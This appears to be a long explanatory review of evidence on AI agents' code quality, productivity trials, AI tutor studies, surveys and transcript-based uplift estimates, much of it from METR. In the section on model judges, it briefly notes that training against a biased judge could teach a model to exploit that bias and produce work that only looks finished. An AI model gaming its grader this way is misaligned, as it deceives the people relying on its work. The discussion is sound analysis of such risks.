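METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a pull request after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The study also used only one harness and one benchmark. A high test score is a poor guide to how much code a maintainer can merge unchanged, but the same agent might produce much more usable code if the maintainer sent back comments.

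Some features of the study favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write them. Acceptance would probably have been lower under the maintainers' usual standard, since all four submissions that passed the automatic tests in the August study had inadequate tests of their own. The fixes were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study, which may help explain why the August results were worse for the agents.

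Other features of the study worked against the AI fixes. The maintainers reviewed old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. If this made them more lenient towards those fixes, the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores for AI are too low.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, for example, have risen sharply since then. The 24-point gap is therefore best read as a result about 2025 agents making small fixes.

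### Tasks that only people can grade

Some work has no automatic test to compare with human judgment. METR wants to know whether AI could take over AI research, which involves deciding what is worth studying as well as writing code. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore included tasks that depend on judgment.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But the summary also quotes METR as rating recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can reach the bar without being good enough for METR to use. The summary doesn't define the bar, so the quotations are better evidence that models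 have improved than of how close they are to producing a useful evaluation.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. That test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains more than a thousand rated arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Ratings like these make a matter of opinion measurable, but if human ratings are the answer key, a model can lose marks for disagreeing with the raters even when it is right.

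METR's other work from 2026 shows a similar contrast. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's June 2026 progress report describes agents at AI companies that finish projects requiring days or weeks of an expert's time when progress is easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

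Progress is hard to track on tasks whose results a program can't check. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that claim to "verifiable tasks", which a program can check. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on other tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Does training on checkable answers explain the gap?

The way companies train models may explain these results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the program checks only whether the code works, the model gets no credit for clear documentation. A good choice of research question is even harder to reward, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

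The August study somewhat supports this idea. Submissions that passed the tests had about the same rates of failure as those that didn't, except for errors in the main function. Writing code that works and writing code that a project would accept seem to be partly separate skills, although 15 submissions are too few to be sure.

The details of the failures fit the explanation less well. Programmers routinely use programs to check formatting, and can use them to measure how much of the code a set of tests covers. Companies could have rewarded models for good formatting and test coverage, yet about three-quarters of the submissions had formatting errors and nearly all had inadequate tests. The failures may therefore be due more to what they chose to reward, or how the agent was instructed, than to what a program can check.

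If checkable rewards were the main cause, the gap should also grow as companies do more training with them. METR has only weak evidence that the gap is growing, and one of its comparisons is evidence against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer, and that models carry over some of what they learn from one kind of task to the other. He acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's ratings of evaluation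 design rose within a year, which is consistent with his argument, but two ratings are too few to show whether judgment is catching up with programming or falling further behind.

Model judges might close the gap by supplying the missing rewards. A judge could compare a pull request's documentation with the project's standards and score it, as a program scores the code. METR suggests that the gap it found is less likely to be a fundamental barrier to progress if such judges work well at scale.

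Whether judges work well in training depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Random errors do limited harm because they tend to average out over thousands of attempts. A consistent bias is worse because the model learns to exploit it. The Center for AI Safety's judge, for instance, was far too lenient with newer models. Training a model to satisfy such a judge could teach it to produce work that only looks finished.

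Model judges therefore seem most promising where the standard is already written down, as it often is for documentation and code style. They seem less promising for research priorities or philosophical arguments, because the judge needs the same judgment that the trained model lacks, and METR found that models still score arguments less well than people do. A developer could test the idea by training a model with such a judge and asking maintainers to review its code from before and after the training, without telling them which is which. If the judge's scores rose but the maintainers accepted no more of the code, the training would have taught the model only to get higher scores from the judge.

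## Trials of whether AI helps people work

A maintainer can judge whether an agent's code is good enough to merge, but that judgment doesn't show whether programmers get more done with AI than without it. To measure that, researchers need to know what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe directly. If the retailer's analyst writes this week's price report in two hours with an AI system, writing it again without the system wouldn't show how long it would have taken the first time, because the analyst would already know the material.

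Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor substitute for a trial. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, which an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. But the keenest students may have practised more, and they might have scored higher anyway.

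Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose the analyst has 40 reports to write and flips a coin before each one to decide whether to use AI. Hard reports are then equally likely to fall on either side, so a difference in average time must come from the AI or from chance, and the more reports there are, the less chance matters. Researchers usually express the result as a percentage:

change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

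A result of −20% means that the work takes 20% less time with AI, so the uplift in speed is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. This uplift is a causal effect because it compares similar people doing similar work with and without AI. Random assignment usually determines only who may use AI, and people can ignore a tool they have. Most trials therefore measure the effect of access, which can be much smaller than the effect of use.

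### Programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Its 16 programmers worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their working time and submitted the code for the project's usual review.

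The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent about 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they were reasonably good at estimating in general but wrong about the effect of AI. Outside experts were wrong about it too. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

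METR defined the tasks before randomly deciding whether programmers could use AI on each one, because AI can inflate other measures of output. The programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain. Counting pull requests has a similar weakness, because a programmer can split one change into several.

The screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, which may help explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, perhaps because experts have less to gain from help. Becker and colleagues said that AI might still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that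 better models might reverse the result even for experts.

### Why the follow-up's figures are unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

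| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial: 10 of the original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial: 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that AI had gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up. Both of the later intervals include zero, however, so the data are also compatible with no effect. A larger trial could narrow the intervals, but METR (2026) describes problems that more data of the same kind would not fix:

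- More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The trial is therefore missing the people who expected the most from it.
- Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept either inconvenience.
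- Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to report the time spent on each task. If a programmer spends 10 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for 40, the task could count as 10 minutes or 50.
- Some programmers produced work of a different quality with AI, for instance by writing more or fewer tests. If the AI-assisted version is better documented, comparing times understates the benefit. If its code is worse, the comparison overstates it.
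- Some left tasks unfinished when the coin ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI looks too short.

METR considers the missing people and missing tasks the most serious of these problems. Both cause selection bias, meaning that the cases in a study differ systematically from those left out.

### How withheld tasks hide a benefit

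One programmer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. An invented example shows what this does to the result. A programmer has ten tasks to do, and AI helps enormously with two of them:

| Tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small fixes | 16 hours | 15.2 hours | −5% |
| Two large rewrites | 20 hours | 4 hours | −80% |
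| All ten | 36 hours | 19.2 hours | −47% |

If the programmer submits only the small fixes, the trial will show a time saving of about 5%, although AI would nearly halve the time for the whole list. Even a perfect coin flip can't prevent this error, because it balances only the tasks that the programmer submits. Recruiting more programmers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

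The size of the error depends partly on how researchers average the results. METR's method in the first trial was closer to averaging the percentage change on each task, regardless of how long the task was. With that method, the saving across all ten tasks would be about 30%, still six times the result the trial would give.

METR points out that only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. This is only partly reassuring, because two of the ten tasks in the example account for nearly all the hours saved.

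The argument that the bias is downward also assumes that programmers know which tasks AI would speed up most. In early 2025 they were wrong about its average effect, but they may still have been right that it helped more with some tasks than with others, and a cut from 20 hours to two is hard to misjudge. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

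### Designs that might work better

METR lists six ways to continue, three of which are experiments. A shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay might persuade people to accept random assignment. This seems the simplest way to stop them withholding tasks, but people who have reorganised their work around agents may still refuse at any pay the trial could afford, and a short trial leaves out long projects.

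Researchers could instead assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. Programmers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, since they could lose AI for the whole trial. The result would also be less precise because differences in skill between programmers would add noise. Those differences largely cancel out when each person works both with and without AI.

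The remaining kind of experiment gives everyone the same task, so nobody can choose an easy or convenient one, but the task is less realistic. Becker and colleagues cite a trial by Peng and colleagues in which programmers built a very basic web server and finished 56% faster with AI. Few programmers build basic web servers for a living, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

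METR's other three options are to study records of AI use, improve its questionnaires, or keep testing what agents can do alone. These avoid the problem of refusal because they don't take AI away from anyone. But none of them directly measures what the same people would have achieved without AI, so they can supplement a trial but not replace it.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 pilot of the same-task design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

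Everyone in the pilot had a modern model, so nobody had to work without AI, but this means the pilot measures only how much a better model adds, not the total effect of using AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the figure for Fable 5 would be 1.8. The older model is still the right comparison for a company that already uses AI and is deciding whether to pay for a newer model.

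Pooling the existing studies does not settle the question either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised trials. Nine measured the time taken, four counted the changes that programmers saved to a project, and one counted lines of code. All 14 appeared between 2022 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about current agents. In a broader review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig and Mailach counted 187 measures related to productivity, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that AI assistants can help programmers but that the evidence doesn't support a single answer for all settings.

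### AI tutors in different classrooms

A person using AI can also finish a task faster but learn less from it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved programmers' productivity but harmed their understanding. Students do exercises to understand the material, so trials of AI tutors measure what students know afterwards.

Three trials reported in 2026 reached very different results. They give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread:

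| Trial | What researchers randomised | Effect of access | A middle-ranking student moves from the 50th percentile to about the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 48 classrooms | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee | Year groups within 18 schools | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | 52nd or 53rd |
| University of Maryland | 30 instructors | −0.37 | 36th |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, in which teachers used Google's AI tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class discussed the results. Only 5% of conversations were attempts to get the tutor to give the answer. Students who used the tutor improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than those in ordinary lessons.

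The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which is wide for a trial with 1,763 students. Students in the same room share a teacher, so 48 classrooms provide much less independent evidence than 1,763 separate students would. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company wrote and ran the tests. Students who started with stronger mathematics skills gained more than those who started with weaker skills.

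In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied students who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. For two years, some year groups spent these sessions on the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints rather than answers. Their scores rose slightly, about as much as earlier studies would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake.

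This trial shows that the whole program helped a little, but it can't show what the AI contributed, because no group of students was randomly given Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The comparison with earlier studies is weaker evidence, since those students and schools may have been different. The trial compared the program with a control group in Tennessee that had teachers and, in many cases, other practice software.

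*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, so a student who would otherwise hire a human tutor would learn no more with the AI tutor, but might save money.

The negative result comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. Of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, half added an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

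The Maryland students mostly asked this assistant for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11.3% of requests involved practice or preparing for a test. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, a teacher organised each session. This difference alone does not establish that the Maryland students let AI do their thinking and learned less as a result.

The usage figures make that explanation hard to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it once. If the whole 0.29 drop came from these users, their grades would have to have fallen by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15). That would move a middle-ranking student to roughly the bottom 3% of the class, in many cases after a single session.

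Access could have lowered grades in some other way, for example if instructors who introduced the assistant also changed how they taught. The lower grades could also be due to chance, since with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could noticeably shift the average. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer, so the trial also provides little evidence about AI tutoring as most people would understand it.

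A larger trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and simulated business clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, and compared each class's results with those of earlier years. Among 7,200 students, access to the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams taken without AI. The trial detected no change in engagement or satisfaction.

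Li and colleagues attribute their result to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign other classes a ready-made tool, so the trial can't separate the effect of the instructors' designs from the effect of having AI at all. The courses in their trial were also mostly in applied science and mathematics, while Maryland's included English and social science.

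The same model could be useful in one classroom and useless in another, depending on what the teacher does with it, whether students use it, and what they would have had instead. A benchmark of a tutor's explanations can't measure these factors.

### Good answers and practical help

Test scores and help to people also differ in laboratory work. Leading models have outperformed experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models also help beginners in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for eight weeks.

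Of the people with AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant. But on screen-based biology tests, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

Only nine people in the laboratory trial completed the main tasks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm, and it tested models from mid-2025. It is therefore weak evidence about how much current models would help, but much better evidence that a high score on written questions can't substitute for a trial with human participants when estimating a model's benefits or risks.

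## Surveys and work records, and why faster is not the same as more valuable

Because trials are expensive and hard to recruit for, researchers also ask people how much AI helps them, and study the conversations, code and other records they leave when using it. Both methods tend to give larger estimates of the gains than trials do. One reason is that AI changes which tasks people choose. If the retailer's analyst can make an interactive price map in one hour instead of 30, the analyst may start making one every week. Each map seems to save 29 hours, but nobody was making maps by hand, and the manager may hardly look at them.

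### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks: the time that a person's tasks from before AI took without it, divided by the time the same tasks take with it.
- Uplift in value: the value of what a person produces in a day with AI, divided by the value of what they produced in a day without it.
- Uplift on new tasks: the time that a person's current tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.

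METR's example is a software engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on documents and half on pull requests. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so a day that produces only documents or only pull requests is worthless.

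| | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day's work before AI | 4 | 4 | 8 hours | 6 hours | √(4 × 4) = 4 |
| A day's work with AI | 4 | 8 | 12 hours | 8 hours | √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 |

The uplift on old tasks is 8 / 6, or +33%. The uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8, or +50%. The uplift in value is 5.66 / 4, or +41%, which falls between them. Under certain assumptions, it always does:

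uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

With AI, the engineer could finish what used to be a full day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same. That would produce 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 33% more than before. If the engineer chooses a different mix, they must find it at least as valuable, so the gain in value is at least 33%.

The new day's work can be worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old. Before AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of it, worth about 3.77. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old mix was worth at least that much.

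Cunningham and Whitfill's *Formal Uplift* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed to infer value from speed: doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much, and people divide their time in the most valuable way. To divide their time that way, people need to know how much AI speeds up each task, but METR's 2025 trial found that programmers can misjudge whether it speeds them up at all.

Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from 60 minutes to 72, but the engineer thinks it helps and switches to two documents and five pull requests a day. The uplift is then 0.91 on old tasks and 0.88 on new tasks, so their order has reversed. The uplift in value is lower than both, at 0.79, because the engineer works more slowly and does too little of the other work. METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs could reverse the inequality in practice. So could time spent learning to use AI, since the benefit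 comes only later.

### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

The three measures are fairly close in the first example because AI only doubles the speed of one task. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who still divides the day equally goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to four.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
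|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The engineer could truthfully say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, but the work is worth only 2.24 times as much as before.

The gap can be much wider for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them faster to do. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares the effect to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than cutting the price of every car. A buyer who used to drive a Toyota gets a better car, but gains less than the full price of a Cadillac because they were never willing to pay that much.

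In "Formal Uplift", the economists Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had risen enormously. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. They think low-value tasks like these may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national economic growth remains modest.

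The analyst's price map shows why time saved is a poor measure of value. The analyst never made the map when it took 30 hours, so it must be worth less than 30 hours of other work. The analyst makes it now that it takes one hour, so it is presumably worth at least that much. Its value could be anywhere between these limits, but a measure of speed always uses the upper one.

Some of these tasks are still worth a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to spend four years on the errors, so counting four years as saved probably overstates the benefit, but the company's software now fails less often.

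### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about their use of AI. It asked them one question about speed and three about value. In two of the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

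The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and expected that figure to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

The lower answers for value fit the theory that people use AI partly for less important work. METR had expected a wider gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The other 36 hours are unchanged, so the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI. That is a speed-up of 3.9x, but the academic's research may have hardly benefited.

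The survey is better evidence that the two quantities differ than it is of how large either one is. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR also recruited through its own staff's contacts, who responded far more often. Two of the value questions should have produced equivalent answers but did not. METR removed ten inconsistent responses, but the consistent ones could still be wrong.

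METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that programmers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's help. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

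Asking what people would give up for AI is another way to test their claims. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, a language model had estimated the salaries, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. A better test would take AI away from some respondents for a month, depending on their answers.

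### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net time saving from AI saved an average of nearly seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They put most of that time back into research.

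Saving seven hours a week is a smaller gain than METR's respondents claimed. If a scientist works 40 hours and would have needed 47 without AI, they work about 1.18 times as fast with it, far below 3x. Laboratory work that AI can't do probably explains part of the difference. The wording may matter too, since it is easier to claim to be three times as fast than to claim that AI saved 80 hours in a week.

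In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. So a scientist can save hours every week without making many more discoveries.

Suppose a scientist takes one week to develop a hypothesis and nine to test it. If AI makes the first stage five times as fast, the whole process takes 9.2 weeks instead of ten, and the scientist produces only 8.7% more results a year. Developing five times as many hypotheses would only lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

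A longer queue of hypotheses could still be useful if it lets scientists choose better ones to test. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study had not examined their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If so, the extra hypotheses may be less valuable on average than the ones they would have pursued before.

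Checking AI's output uses up some of the saved time. Hall reports that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking has about five and a quarter left. The researchers also recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. The survey is therefore better evidence of where scientists feel held back than of how many hours the average scientist saves.

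### Estimating the time saved from transcripts

Records avoid the need to remember what happened. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. It calculated a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

To measure the time spent with AI, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person had typed at least one message. It counted a window once even if the person was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, it used two language models. One summarised the agent's actions, and the other used the summaries and the code changes to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did work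 such as setting up the agents.

The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person at the top ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff were, for several reasons:

- Some tasks would not have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, this applied to three and a half of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.
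- People use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who works four hours with it at 4x and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speed-up of 2.5x.
- Staff specialise, so they would have done their own tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer.
- The model judge usually gave longer times than people did. METR had only 34 human estimates to compare with, and the judge's were typically within a factor of two or three of them.

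The time spent working with AI is also uncertain. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing anything adds nothing to the total, while typing a single word adds ten minutes. METR asked several staff members for their own estimates, and all were lower than those from the transcripts. The method can probably distinguish almost no time savings from a tenfold speedup, but not a threefold speedup from a fivefold one.

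### From conversations to the whole economy

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Tamkin and McCrory, applied a similar method to 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by 80%. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database, weighted the tasks by wages, and calculated the effect on the American economy.

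METR summarises the calculation this way. Claude is regularly used for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, so the gain is:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

This is the estimate of roughly 17% that METR discusses. Anthropic assumes AI will take ten years to reach universal adoption, so it spreads the gain over that period and reports 1.8% a year. It describes the result as an exercise and not a forecast, since models are likely to improve in that time.

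The logarithm in the formula implies that people spend the same share of their time on the faster tasks as before. Cunningham shows how much this matters for a fivefold speed-up of tasks that take up 10% of a person's time:

| How well more of the faster task can replace other work | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.7% |
| Moderately, so that its share of time stays the same | 17.5% |
| Well (an elasticity of substitution of 2) | 40% |
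| Perfectly, so that the person does nothing else | 400% |

The scientist who waits nine weeks for every test is in the top row. A translator who could fill the day with text that AI handles well would be near the bottom. Measuring the speed-up more precisely would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about what people can do with the time they save.

METR's main objection concerns the breadth of O\*NET tasks. Tamkin and McCrory weighted tasks by how people worked before AI, which normally underestimates the gain in value. But each O\*NET task is a broad group, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". A fivefold speed-up in writing a memo from material the user supplies doesn't mean that everything in the group became five times as fast. People may do more of the quick tasks within a group while the total time they spend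 on it stays the same.

If the fivefold speed-up applied to only a fifth of the old work in each group, the same formula would give a gain of about 3.5%. METR does not know the true fraction, so its objection shows only that the 17% could be much too high.

The 80% saving is also uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory could not see how long people spent checking or improving Claude's work after the conversation. They tested Claude's time estimates against the known times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's result is encouraging, given that it had seen only each task's title and description, but the developers' result means that even they often misjudge how long a job will take.

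### Counting lines of code

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company cautions that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing. His simplest model resembles the example with documents and pull requests. Research depends on code and on everything else, such as choosing experiments and discussing results:

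uplift in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code means about 2.83 (√8) times as much research.

The rise in research output hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would move to other tasks once coding became quick. They would spend only 17% of their time coding, so they would have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and research output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a good replacement, they would spend 83% of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast, and research output would rise 2.91-fold. These results are similar partly by coincidence, and they would differ more if the increase in code were not close to eightfold.

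When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the result fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2.

The calculation depends more heavily on assumptions about the code itself and how people spend their time:

| Assumption | Uplift in the simplest model |
|---|---|
| Kwa's starting assumptions | 2.83 |
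| Researchers spent 30% of their time coding, not 50% | 1.87 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same result | 2.09 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code, as Nate Rush suggests | 1.58 |

The 1.83 figure is a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain most of the recent increase, because output rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level in a single quarter, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the previous ones.

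Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. In his counterexample, AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value. Kwa himself lists code that METR's staff would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Rush's objection seems stronger than Kwa's conclusion allows, because wordiness and low value can occur together and compound the error in the estimate.

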